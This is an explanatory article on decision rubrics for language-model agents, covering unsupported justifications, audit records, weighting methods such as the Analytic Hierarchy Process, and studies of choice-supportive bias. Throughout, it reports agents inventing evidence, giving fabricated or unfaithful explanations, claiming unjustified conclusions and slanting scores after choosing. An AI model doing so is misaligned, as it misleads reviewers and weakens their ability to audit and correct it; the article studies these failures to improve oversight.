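# Decision Rubrics for Language-Model Agents: Effects on Hallucinated Justifications and on Audit

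## What a decision rubric is and what it is meant to improve

A decision rubric is a written set of criteria for making a choice. It may also include weights, scoring levels and a rule for combining the scores. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. In the past few years, researchers and companies have started writing them for large language models and for agents built on those models. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as searching, calling tools or approving a request, as well as answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, rates agents as riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

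An agent can make a choice by reasoning in ordinary prose, with no required criteria or fields. This free-form reasoning is the usual comparison for a decision rubric. With a rubric, the operator makes the agent state its criteria, weigh them, score each option and save the result. The saved rubric, scores, evidence, choice and context form the decision record. Operators can hope that a rubric will reduce invented reasons and leave a record from which someone can later establish why the agent chose as it did.

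Invented reasons are a form of hallucination, which is false or misleading output that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in a hard exam. Training and testing both reward guessing, because a guess sometimes earns marks and an admission of ignorance does not. Agents can go wrong in more ways than chatbots, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) extends the term to errors in execution, perception, memory and communication. The narrower kind discussed here is the unsupported justification, in which the available evidence does not support the reason an agent states for its choice. An agent can give one even when all its tool calls run without error.

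An audit is a formal review of whether a system or organisation complies with the relevant rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical office agent that reads customer records and sends an email, after which the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. A reviewer must then find out what happened, whether it broke policy and who or what was responsible. Auditability is the degree to which a later reviewer can establish what the agent did, under which rules and on what evidence, and which component did it.

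### From marking essays to steering agents

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubric to educational measurement and give it four properties. Its criteria are explicit, the relations between them are stated, they divide into independent units, and an evaluator can verify each unit separately. Early language-model developers mostly worked without rubrics. A person or a model gave an answer one overall mark or picked the better of two answers, so the developers learned little about what was wrong with a weak answer.

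Rubrics were first used for grading, often by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output or actions. Some are very large. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. Such work is expensive, which is one reason developers began using models to draft the criteria.

Developers then began to train models on rubric scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the typical reward as

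r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, s the score on criterion cₖ, and wₖ the weight of that criterion. A weighted sum like this is one example of an aggregation rule, the rule that turns scores on single criteria into one choice. Shan and Shao start the lineage with Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that used a fixed list of written principles to guide a model's training feedback.

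In the most recent work, the agent uses the rubric during the task. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a research agent that, before it starts searching, writes its own checklist of facts to find, connections its answer should draw, and things to avoid. But much of what researchers know about rubrics still comes from grading finished text, such as essays and chatbot answers, and those findings may not hold for an agent that spends money.

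### A purchasing agent and two suppliers

Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies can now give agents a budget and selection rules and let them buy software. Suppose such an agent scores suppliers A and B from 0 to 10, where a higher score for price means a cheaper offer.

| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
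| Delivery | 0.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Security | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.3 | 7.1 |

A's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.3. B's is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.1, so the agent orders from A.

Swapping the weights of price and delivery would make B win by 7.7 to 6.7. Without any weights there would be no winner, because A is better on price and security and B is better on delivery. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) treats this as a general defect of rubrics that list criteria but don't explain how to settle conflicts between them. Whoever applies such a rubric has to supply the missing trade-off, often without saying so.

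Now suppose a reviewer asks where A's 9 for security came from. The agent's note cites a security certificate that appears in none of the documents the agent had. If the reviewer changes the security score to 0, A's total drops to 5.5 and B wins comfortably. Even a security score of 8 would leave the suppliers tied, so A's win depends on a single point of an unsupported score. The arithmetic in the table was correct, so a reviewer who only rechecked the sums would have approved the purchase.

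Scoring the missing certificate as 0 is a policy choice. A sensible buyer might ask about it before ordering from anyone, because A may hold a certificate that nobody sent. A single number from 0 to 10 doesn't distinguish "we found no certificate" from "there is no certificate". *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a system for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements, keeps these cases apart by marking each condition as unknown, established true or established false.

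### Correct, grounded, complete, faithful

Suppose A has no certificate, so B is the correct choice, meaning the one the buyer's rules give on the true facts. The agent could still choose B for an irrelevant reason and give an unsupported justification. For example, it might choose B because B is at the top of the list, but write only that B won a security award, which no document mentions.

A reason is grounded when the material the agent had supports its factual claims. An agent that picks A and writes "A made the cheaper offer" has given a grounded reason, even though it chose wrongly and skipped two of the three criteria. If list order actually caused the choice, the agent has also misreported the cause. Models often give ungrounded reasons even when the relevant text is short and available to them. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026)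 had small open models choose between candidates with brief profiles and explain what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained what the model said was missing.

A justification is complete when it states every ground the governing rules require. The agent's original table covers price, delivery and security, so it is complete even though the certificate is invented. If the agent had actually chosen A because of list order, the table would still be complete, but it would have no other merit. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found incomplete grounds in an average of 40.2% of correct responses, using a test that is stricter than this definition because it also checks the evidence.

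A justification is faithful if it names the factors that produced the choice. An agent that orders from A solely because of the imaginary certificate, and says so, gives a faithful justification that fails on the other three counts. The reverse case is more troubling for an auditor. An agent might score every criterion from real documents but choose B because of list order, and the table would not show this.

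Detecting a fabricated explanation takes an experiment. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports one in which researchers inserted into a model's reasoning a reason to leave out an expected name, then asked the model to explain the omission. In one explanation they class as fabricated, the model said it left out Einstein because he did most of his work before the twentieth century. The question was about the twentieth century, and without the inserted reason the model had named Einstein in about 99% of its answers.

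Rastogi supplied the fact a model had called missing and asked again. One model said it rejected a film because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a death date, the model switched to that film, but an unrelated sentence of similar length did not have the same effect. In that case the stated reason seems to have mattered. Across the three experimental designs, the named fact changed significantly more choices than an irrelevant sentence in only one (odds ratio 3.57). The strongest effect depended on where a sentence was added, regardless of its content. An irrelevant sentence changed more choices when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than when it was added to the profile of an option the model had never mentioned.

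Weights raise the same problem. An agent's stated weight for a criterion is the importance it says it gives that criterion, and its revealed weight is the importance estimated from many of its choices. The purchasing agent's stated weight for price is 0.5. If several hundred of its orders follow delivery times much more closely than price, 0.5 is a poor description of how it buys.

### Why a rubric might help, and how to find out

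A rubric may reduce unsupported justifications because it breaks one verdict into small claims, each of which needs its own evidence. An unsupported claim such as "A is the more secure supplier" is easier to overlook in a paragraph of prose than a security score of 9 beside an empty evidence field. A rubric can also include a level for "no evidence found", which gives the agent an accepted alternative to guessing. It is unclear whether this is enough to offset the habit of guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, since the habit comes from training, while the rubric is only added later, in the prompt.

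A rubric could also increase the number of false justifications, because models tend to fill in a field that requires a reason. In Rastogi's pilot, models named something a rejected candidate lacked in 20.8% of cases when not asked for it, and in 72.5% when asked directly. Accuracy hardly changed (68.4% and 68.2%), and neither did the share of specific rejections that the candidate's profile contradicted. Asking therefore produced more reasons, and about the same proportion of them were false. An evaluation of a rubric should count both the share of reasons that are false and the number of decisions containing at least one false reason.

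A rubric should leave a usable record if it keeps criteria, scores and evidence in separate fields. A reviewer can then recalculate the total, check for a piece of evidence such as a certificate, and see how its absence affects the result. The operator also needs to choose carefully how the scores are combined. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) points out that when the combining rules are only text in a prompt, the language model carries them out internally, where nobody can inspect the steps. Its system converts the rubric into a graph before any answers arrive, then combines the judgments using fixed operations that leave a trace a reviewer can replay. Even so, Nian and colleagues show that a record missing a single required field can make a policy question undecidable.

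A fair test of the rubric's effect on reasons would give the same model the same cases and documents, once with the rubric and once with free-form reasoning, and have someone check every stated reason against the documents. Some cases should have evidence missing, as with the certificate. The two conditions should allow similar amounts of computation, or a benefit from thinking longer could look like a benefit from the rubric. A separate test of the record would give human reviewers records from both conditions, some with planted faults, and count the faults they find. Neither test would establish that the stated reasons are faithful, which requires changing a stated factor and running the choice again.

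Khosravi and Huo run something close to the test for reasons on agents that use tools. Their 480 tasks draw on public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances, and a program rather than an LLM judge scores the results. On 26.7% of tasks, an agent that could see the requirements still reported conclusions that its own checks didn't justify. With PRIME, a separate program blocks any such conclusion, so the rate was zero by design. The 26.7% is more informative because most rubrics in use are closer to the first condition, where the agent can see the requirements but may disregard them. Most of the experiments used one open model from 2024 and didn't match total computation across conditions, so the exact rate may not carry over to current agents. Khosravi and Huo also warn that a conclusion can pass the program and still be false if a rule or a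 recorded check is wrong.

### Guiding, checking and documenting

Operators use rubrics at different stages, and evidence about one use may not apply to another. A rubric can guide the agent's own choice, as the checklist in *RubricEM* does. A person, a program or an LLM judge can also use a rubric to check the agent's work. Finally, a rubric can document a choice the agent has already made.

*Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines guiding and checking in an agent that researches by searching the web. Before each step, a specially trained model writes a short weighted rubric for what the next action should accomplish. The agent proposes an action, and another model checks it against the rubric before it runs. If the proposal fails, the agent gets one retry. On a benchmark of scientific questions, the agent scored 72.76 without a rubric, 74.08 with the rubric as guidance only,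 and 74.80 with checking added. When an untrained model wrote the rubrics, the agent scored 72.44 even with checking, slightly lower than with no rubric. These differences are small, and they measure the quality of research answers, not whether the agent's reasons for its choices were true. They suggest that guidance and checking each help, and that a badly written rubric can remove the benefit of both.

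A checker also needs more than the agent's own account. A careful checker that sees only the supplier table would confirm that 7.3 is higher than 7.1. It would also need the documents to have a chance of noticing that the certificate is missing.

Scores documented after a choice are the weakest evidence that the criteria produced it. If the agent has already ordered from A when it receives a request for scores, it knows which total has to be higher, and with the other scores in place, any security score above 8 will produce that result. Choice-supportive bias, the tendency to rate an option more highly after picking it, could have the same effect without any intent to mislead. The resulting table may well be grounded and complete, and a reviewer who saw only the table could not tell whether the agent filled it in before or after choosing. Khosravi and Huo address part of this problem by fixing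 the rules before the first check and storing a hash of them, a digital fingerprint that would reveal a later change.

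## Who writes the criteria, and when

An agent that fills in its scores after choosing can adjust them to fit the choice, and it has even more freedom if it also writes the criteria and weights then. In the purchasing example, where A won by 7.3 to 7.1, moving 0.04 of the weight from price to delivery makes B win by 7.22 to 7.18. Few buyers could say whether price deserves 0.50 or 0.46, so a reviewer would have little basis for objecting to either. The reviewer would do better to ask who set the weights, and what that person or model knew about the suppliers at the time.

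### People, in advance

In the simplest arrangement, people write the criteria before any options arrive. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes this as a first step for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members vote on spending with blockchain tokens. It uses Question-Option-Criteria, a method from design research in which participants state a question, list the options, agree on weighted criteria, and rate each option on each criterion. In the first stage, members do all the rating against predefined criteria and weights. Later, agents playing different stakeholders rate the options and members make the final decision. In the last stage, agents do both.

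The output is a profile of scores. A rejected applicant might learn that a project scored well on expected return and badly on security, which is more useful than a count of no votes. Jansen and Verdot present a design without experimental results, so their paper provides no evidence that the profiles would be accurate.

People also find it hard to write criteria. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) asked ten pairs of law master's students to write three to seven criteria for each of a set of legal questions, then compare the criteria two at a time. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, turns such comparisons into weights and checks them for consistency. For example, someone who puts price above delivery and delivery above security should not put security above price.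 The students had trained with an expert in the method, but the researchers still discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. A purchasing department would probably do better on purchases it makes every week.

### Documents

Many organisations have already written down what matters to them in guidelines, regulations and plans. RAD, a system from Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), extracts criteria from such documents. The user supplies the documents, a description of the decision and a list of options. RAD splits the documents at their headings, retrieves the passages most relevant to the description, and has a language model draw one criterion from each passage. The model then judges which criteria influence which others, and RAD arranges them in levels.

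To set the weights, a manager agent picks five relevant fields and creates an expert agent for each. The experts rank the criteria and give reasons, and the manager turns the average ranking into weights. A model then scores each option from 1 to 9 on each criterion, and RAD adds up the weighted scores and writes a report. The criteria should help an auditor, because each comes from a passage that a person can look up.

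Wu and colleagues tested the reports on 50 decision requests for each of two document sets, one about writing prompts for ChatGPT and the other about treating COVID-19. An LLM judge compared pairs of reports. On the prompt-writing set, it preferred full RAD to a version without the hierarchy and weights in 70% of comparisons on evidence-based reasoning. Both versions had the extracted criteria, so this result doesn't measure the value of extracting them. RAD also beat GraphRAG, a method that retrieves material through a network of entities and relations, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the criteria. The judge compared finished reports, so invented evidence could have helped a report win if it was well presented.

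In a separate test of the criteria, Wu and colleagues wrote 30 imaginary decisions about electric vehicles and endangered species and asked a model whether a criterion from RAD or a distractor suited each decision better. The model picked RAD's criterion about 95% of the time. This was an easy test, because the distractor came from an unrelated passage. A harder test would have been to check whether RAD had missed anything important.

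### Several agents whose proposals are merged

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) automates the Question-Option-Criteria procedure. The input is a question, such as whether to fund a project. Agents representing different stakeholders each propose options and criteria, and the system merges the proposals and removes duplicates. The agents then weight the criteria and rate the options, and the option with the highest weighted sum wins. The individual ratings remain available, so a reviewer can look for an agent whose scores are far from the rest.

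Jansen and Pehlke ran the procedure with seven models on 102 investment proposals that a real DAO had already voted on, approving 70. GPT-5 agreed with the DAO on 53 proposals, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b agreed on 75. Approving every proposal would have matched the DAO on 70, more than GPT-5 did and only five fewer than gpt-oss-20b.

Jansen and Pehlke also penalized each model 10 points for approving a proposal the DAO had rejected and 1 point for rejecting one it had approved. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty of the seven models, at 76, and they conclude that larger models tend to be more cautious and aware of risk. A system that rejected every proposal would have had a penalty of 70. GPT-5 may well have been right in some of its disagreements, since a DAO's vote isn't a reliable measure of the right decision, but these data can't show it. The experiment also didn't test the same models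 without the procedure, and nobody checked the agents' reasons against the proposals.

Merging criteria can remove information as well as duplicates. When Han and colleagues combined their students' criteria for questions about judicial ethics, different groups had written "transparency", "professional neutrality" and "conflict of interest", and the researchers kept only the last to cover all three. A judge can be secretive without a conflict of interest, so a decision based on secrecy would not clearly fit any criterion in the merged list. A reviewer would need the original proposals to notice the gap.

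Agents that agree on how to weight criteria may still weight them badly. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) describes agents that help schedule appointments at a clinic. Each agent plays a stakeholder and scores the importance of the criteria, then sees the other agents' scores and revises its own over several rounds. The study assesses agreement separately from whether the scores respond to conditions at the clinic and whether each agent keeps the priorities of its role. Agents could converge on identical weights that don't change even when the clinic is running hours late.

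### The agent itself, before it starts work

In *RubricEM*, the agent that does the research also writes the criteria. It uses the user's question to write a checklist before its first search. The checklist might require the answer to define a particular technical term, or to avoid presenting industry blogs as academic consensus. After each search, the agent compares the evidence with the checklist and decides whether to continue. Before answering, it has to match the evidence to each criterion and plan the text.

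An 8-billion-parameter model trained to work this way averaged 55.5 across four benchmarks of long research answers. DR Tulu, the closest earlier system, averaged 53.6. No ablation isolates the rubric's effect. The closest test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same search tools, on a benchmark of 100 research questions. Gemini scored higher with the full RubricEM instructions than with ReAct, a standard prompt in which an agent alternates between thinking and acting. But the full instructions also added a research plan, an evaluation after every search and a compulsory review, and any of these could have produced the gain. The benchmark graded the finished reports, so it can't show whether the agent gave truer reasons for its choices.

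The most obvious incentive for an agent to write easy criteria is that it will be graded on them. RubricEM's training removes this incentive by never using an agent's checklist to grade that agent. A separate judge model compares several attempts at the same question and writes its own scoring criteria.

The developers also had to enforce writing the criteria first. They generated training examples with Gemini 3.1 Pro, splitting the instructions in two so that the first call covered only planning and prohibited an answer. The model still sometimes answered from memory without searching, or omitted the rubric, and the developers discarded those examples. An operator who only asks for criteria first should therefore check that the model wrote them before its answer.

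### Why timing matters

The classic evidence on timing comes from studies of people. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, had participants assess a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education, or well educated with little street experience. Participants favoured the man by changing their view of the job so that it required whichever credentials he had. They rated his strengths no differently from those of a woman with the same background. A second experiment, about a professorship in women's studies, found the same pattern in favour of the woman.

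In a third experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between biased criteria and biased choices, because the experimenters varied when people set the criteria and the choices changed with it.

These participants did not yet know the applicant's gender, which matters because writing criteria before announcing a decision would be a much weaker safeguard if the writer already had a favourite. Weeks before announcing a decision, a buyer who prefers A could draft a security requirement that only A can meet, and the document's date would not reveal that preference.

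By this standard, several of the systems above offer less protection than their order of steps suggests. In Jansen and Pehlke's procedure, agents propose options and criteria together. In Han and colleagues' system, the model is given the question and every possible answer before it generates criteria. RAD comes closer to the human experiment, since its extraction step uses the passages and the description of the decision, and the options enter only at scoring. Even there, a user could reveal a preference in the description. RubricEM's agent writes its checklist before searching, but it may remember an answer from training, as Gemini's tendency to skip the search suggests.

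Criteria written with the answers in view can still accompany better decisions. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3% of legal questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 78.3% when instructed to work through the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). A team of automatically generated agents raised this to 81.7%. Small models from Mistral and Meta did noticeably worse with the AHP instructions than with the ordinary prompt. These results don't show whether a model adjusted its criteria to suit an answer it already preferred, because a model could do that and still be right.

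### Models that favour what they have chosen

Language models show a related bias after they make a choice. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* by adapting two kinds of psychological experiment.

The first tested recall in 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. An agent chose one option from each of five pairs. Each option had ten features, some attractive ("very comfortable seats") and some not ("unidentified rattling sound"). In the same conversation, the agent then received a list of features, including new ones, and had to say which option each belonged to. The original descriptions were still in the conversation, so an agent could in principle have answered perfectly by looking back.

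Most models were more likely to attribute a positive feature to the option they had chosen. Results for negative features were mixed. GPT models tended to attribute these to the chosen option as well, which suggests a tendency to attribute all features to the choice rather than a bias towards favouring it. Most of the other models tended to attribute negative features to the rejected option, as people do, and some showed this bias more strongly than people. Within a family and generation, larger models were generally less biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. Most models recognised the new features as new, so the errors mainly concerned facts that were in the text.

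The purchasing agent would make this kind of error if it credited A with a delivery guarantee that B had offered. Its justification would be unsupported, and a reviewer with both offers could catch the error.

The second test did not rely on memory. An agent chose between two job candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral traits, assigned at random. A second agent learned of the decision and interpreted both candidates' neutral traits. GPT-4o then rated each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Zhuang and colleagues ran this 50 times on each of 19 models. All 19 interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or positively. The pattern also appeared in four other kinds of decision, including healthcare and public policy.

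This bias would be harder for an auditor to catch. Suppose the files show that suppliers A and B have each had the same managers for 20 years. An agent could write "stable leadership" for A and "resistant to change" for B. Both notes would cite a real fact, so an auditor would notice the slant only by comparing them.

Zhuang and colleagues gave a similar task to 284 people, most of whom had a degree or were studying for one. On average, they gave the neutral traits of the option they chose a score of 2.11 and those of the option they rejected a score of −2.17, a gap of 4.28. Many of the models had smaller gaps, and the researchers conclude that some agents can be better evaluators than educated people, at least with respect to this bias.

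That comparison depends on a detail of the prompt. The people were judging their own choices, but in the standard prompt Zhuang and colleagues told the model only that a candidate "was chosen". Changing this to "was chosen by you" raised the chosen candidate's score from 2.30 to 3.50 and lowered the rejected candidate's from −1.6 to −2.3. The gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8, exceeding the human gap. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as an effect of perceived control. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 2.30 has a reported standard error of 2.09. The tests they report also compare chosen with rejected candidates under each wording, but don't test whether the gap grew.

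Later work on a different task supports the idea that ownership matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick with it. This tendency vanished when the experimenters told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant.

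The two studies aren't fully comparable, because the evaluating agent in Zhuang and colleagues' standard test was biased without being told that it had made the choice. A model may treat someone's decision as a sign that the chosen candidate is better, which is not an absurd inference, and let this affect how it interprets the other facts. Models may stick with their own answers for a different reason.

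Zhuang and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are now several generations old. Their finding about size gives some reason to expect less bias from today's much stronger models, but it would be risky to assume that the bias has gone. The tasks were also simple, with no tools and nothing at stake, and no agent had a rubric.

### Would criteria fixed in advance prevent this?

Committing to criteria early stops people from bending them, but the same remedy may not work for models. Although models also favour what they have chosen, the two sets of experiments found bias in different places. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants saw the applicants' strengths accurately but bent the criteria. Zhuang and colleagues' models misattributed or slanted the features, and the researchers did not ask them how important any criterion was.

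Fixing the purchasing agent's weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would stop it from moving weight to delivery after it had come to prefer B, but the agent could still read B's vague statement about data protection generously and raise B's security score from 7 to 9. That change alone would raise B's total from 7.1 to 7.5, above A's. Detailed scoring levels would make this harder, because "9 requires a current certificate from an accredited body" is less open to interpretation than "excellent".

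Hiding the choice from the scoring agent would address the models' bias more directly. The agent could score both suppliers from the documents before a program applies the weights and chooses, so it would have no choice to defend while scoring. It might still form a preference as it reads, so scoring each supplier in a separate conversation would be safer, though the scores might then be less comparable.

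None of these studies varied when a model wrote its criteria while holding everything else constant, so the benefit of writing them first remains an inference. A direct test could copy the design of Uhlmann and Cohen. The same model would write weights for the same purchase before seeing the suppliers, after seeing them but before choosing, or after choosing. Experimenters would randomly swap the suppliers' strengths, so that the supplier the model tends to prefer, perhaps because its name is famous, is sometimes the cheap one and sometimes the fast one. If the weights shift to match that supplier's strengths in the second and third conditions but not in the first, early commitment works for the same reason it worked in people. If the weights don't shift in any condition, the order makes little difference to them, and operators should worry more about the scores.

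### When early criteria miss something

Criteria fixed early can miss important points, because whoever writes them can't foresee every case. Wu and colleagues gave RAD seven pairs of good and bad prompts from an OpenAI guide that was not among its source documents. RAD chose the good prompt in five pairs. In three of the seven, its criteria lacked the point that the guide used to separate good from bad, such as using punctuation to divide the instructions from the context, because the source documents didn't mention it.

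RAD got one of those three right anyway, because the good prompt also scored higher on describing the problem clearly. An outcome check would have counted this as a success. Only someone who compared the criteria with the guide would have seen that RAD lacked the relevant criterion and might fail on the next similar pair.

Suppose a purchasing agent learns, after fixing its weights, that supplier A is about to go bankrupt. None of the three criteria covers this, so A still wins by 7.3 to 7.1. An agent that follows the rubric to the letter will order from a company that may never deliver, and its record of the decision will look in order.

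So the agent needs some way to revise its criteria, but this again lets it fit them to an option it already prefers, which early commitment was meant to prevent. *RubricEM* lets the agent update its checklist when new information invalidates its initial assumptions. This is a sensible rule for research, where the first search often shows that the question is more complicated than it looked. But the agent decides whether an assumption has failed, and if it already prefers an option, it can usually find a failed assumption to justify changing the checklist.

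Under a stricter rule for purchases, whether the agent could change the criteria would depend on what prompted the change. News of a possible bankruptcy would be a new fact and would justify adding a criterion for financial stability, whichever supplier it concerned. The agent should then apply the criterion to both suppliers, including B, whose accounts may be no better. Changing the weight for delivery to 0.34 after seeing that B has narrowly lost is much harder to defend, because the agent has learned nothing except the result. Some cases will fall in between. For example, an agent might realise while reading the offers that late delivery would shut down a factory, which it could have known from the start. A person should probably decide whether to approve that kind of change after seeing the old and new weights and both sets of totals.

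## Turning criteria into a choice: weights, scores and totals

An agent with fixed criteria and honest scores still needs a rule that turns them into one choice. The usual rule, and the one the purchasing agent followed, is the weighted sum:

total(a) = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ(a)

Here a is an option, sₖ(a) is its score on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1, and the agent chooses the option with the highest weighted total.

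Supplier A won by 7.3 to 7.1 with weights of 0.5 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.2 for security. Suppose the buyer then decides that delivery matters as much as price.

| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Delivery | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Security | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 7.4 |

B wins on exactly the same scores. A little algebra shows what the buyer is deciding here. A is 2 points ahead on price, 4 behind on delivery and 2 ahead on security, and the weights of price and security together make up whatever delivery leaves over. A's lead is therefore

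2·w(price) − 4·w(delivery) + 2·w(security) = 2 − 6·w(delivery)

Supplier A wins if delivery has less than a third of the weight, and supplier B wins if it has more. How the buyer divides the rest between price and security doesn't change which one wins. A reviewer can therefore ask only whether delivery deserves more than a third, without debating whether price should be 0.50 or 0.46.

Weights also mean little without the scale of the scores. Some methods stretch each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10. A would then have 10 for price, 0 for delivery and 10 for security, and B would have the reverse. With the weights in the table, A would now win by 6 to 4, because stretching turns B's modest deficits on price and security into 10-point gaps. Reproducing the choice therefore requires a record of the scaling as well as the weights.

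A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A supplier with 10 for price, 10 for delivery and 0 for security would total 8.0 under either set of weights and beat both A and B. A buyer who would never accept such a supplier needs a separate rule, such as a minimum security score.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Han and colleagues' law students used, derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. These are easier to judge than the weights themselves, since few people can say offhand that price deserves 0.57 of the weight. The buyer sets out a hierarchy with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom, then compares the criteria two at a time. Each comparison is rated from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important, 3 slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very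 strongly and 9 extremely. If price is rated 2 against delivery, delivery is rated 1/2 against price.

Suppose the buyer puts price over delivery at 2, delivery over security at 2, and price over security at 4.

| | Price | Delivery | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Delivery | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

To get the weights, the buyer divides each entry by the sum of its column and then averages each row. If aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, and n is the number of criteria, then

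wᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ ( aᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖⱼ )

The columns add up to 7/4, 7/2 and 7. After the division every column reads 4/7, 2/7, 1/7, so those are the weights. Delivery has 2/7, which is less than a third, and A wins by about 7.29 to 7.00. (In their main text, Han and colleagues print this formula with the indices reversed. Anyone who applied it literally would give price 1/7 and security 4/7, the opposite of what the buyer meant. The guidelines for their students describe the correct procedure.)

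These three answers fit together perfectly, since 2 × 2 = 4. Real answers seldom do, so the method includes a check. The buyer multiplies the matrix by the weights, divides each result by the corresponding weight, and averages. The average approximates a quantity called λmax, which equals n when the comparisons are perfectly consistent and is larger when they aren't. Two more steps turn it into a consistency ratio:

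CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI

RI, the random index, is the typical CI of a matrix of random comparisons, and it is 0.58 for three criteria. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.1 is acceptable. In the example, λmax is 3, so the ratio is 0.

Now suppose the buyer still puts price over delivery at 2 and delivery over security at 2, but puts security over price at 4. The first two answers imply that price is four times as important as security, and the third reverses this. λmax is about 3.92, CI is about 0.46, and the consistency ratio is about 0.79, nearly eight times the limit.

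The circular answers still produce normal-looking weights of about 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. With these, A wins by less than 0.02. A reviewer could see the contradiction only in the comparisons, so if the agent saves the weights and discards the matrix, nobody can run the check later.

Passing the check doesn't make the weights sensible. A buyer who consistently confused price with security would get a perfect ratio. Failing it doesn't always mean muddled thinking, either. In an example that Han and colleagues print, a group of students rated the subject of a passage 5 over its precision, and its precision 5 over its consistency of wording. To be perfectly consistent, they would have had to rate subject 25 over consistency of wording, but the scale stops at 9. They wrote 7, which gives a ratio of about 0.16, and even a 9 would have left them just above the limit.

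### Language models and the hierarchy process

GPT-4o-mini's gains from this procedure look less impressive beside Han and colleagues' full results. Their test set, LEGAL-AHP, has 60 questions of four kinds: what type of trademark a name is, whether a judge's conduct is ethical, which body of law governs a contract, and what function a paragraph serves in a court decision. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples, and every other method also received worked examples.

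The researchers tried the procedure in four forms. One put all the instructions in a single prompt. Another gave one agent three prompts in sequence, for criteria, comparisons and totals. The other two used teams of agents. The researchers wrote the roles for one, and a coordinating agent invented them for each question in the other. All the models were small, and the three open ones had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

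| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 73.3% | 71.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Procedure in one prompt | 78.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| One agent, three prompts | 70.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Team with written roles | 61.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 36.7% |
| Team with invented roles | 81.7% | 65.0% | not tested | not tested |

Only two of the 14 results with the procedure are better than the same model's result without it, and both belong to GPT-4o-mini. It went from about 44 questions right out of 60 to 47 in one case and 49 in the other. With so few questions, a gain of three could easily be luck, and a gain of five isn't much stronger evidence. The gain was also concentrated in questions about the function of paragraphs, where GPT-4o-mini went from about 7 right out of 15 to 12 with the invented team, while on trademarks it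 dropped from 11 to 10.

Han and colleagues conclude that the procedure helps models strong enough to follow it. The Llama and Mistral results fit this, and current models are much stronger than any of these. But GPT-4o-mini also did worse than its own baseline with two of the four forms, so model strength can't fully explain the results. The models also had to do the comparisons and arithmetic themselves, and no prompt included an instruction to calculate a consistency ratio, the check Han and colleagues had applied to the students.

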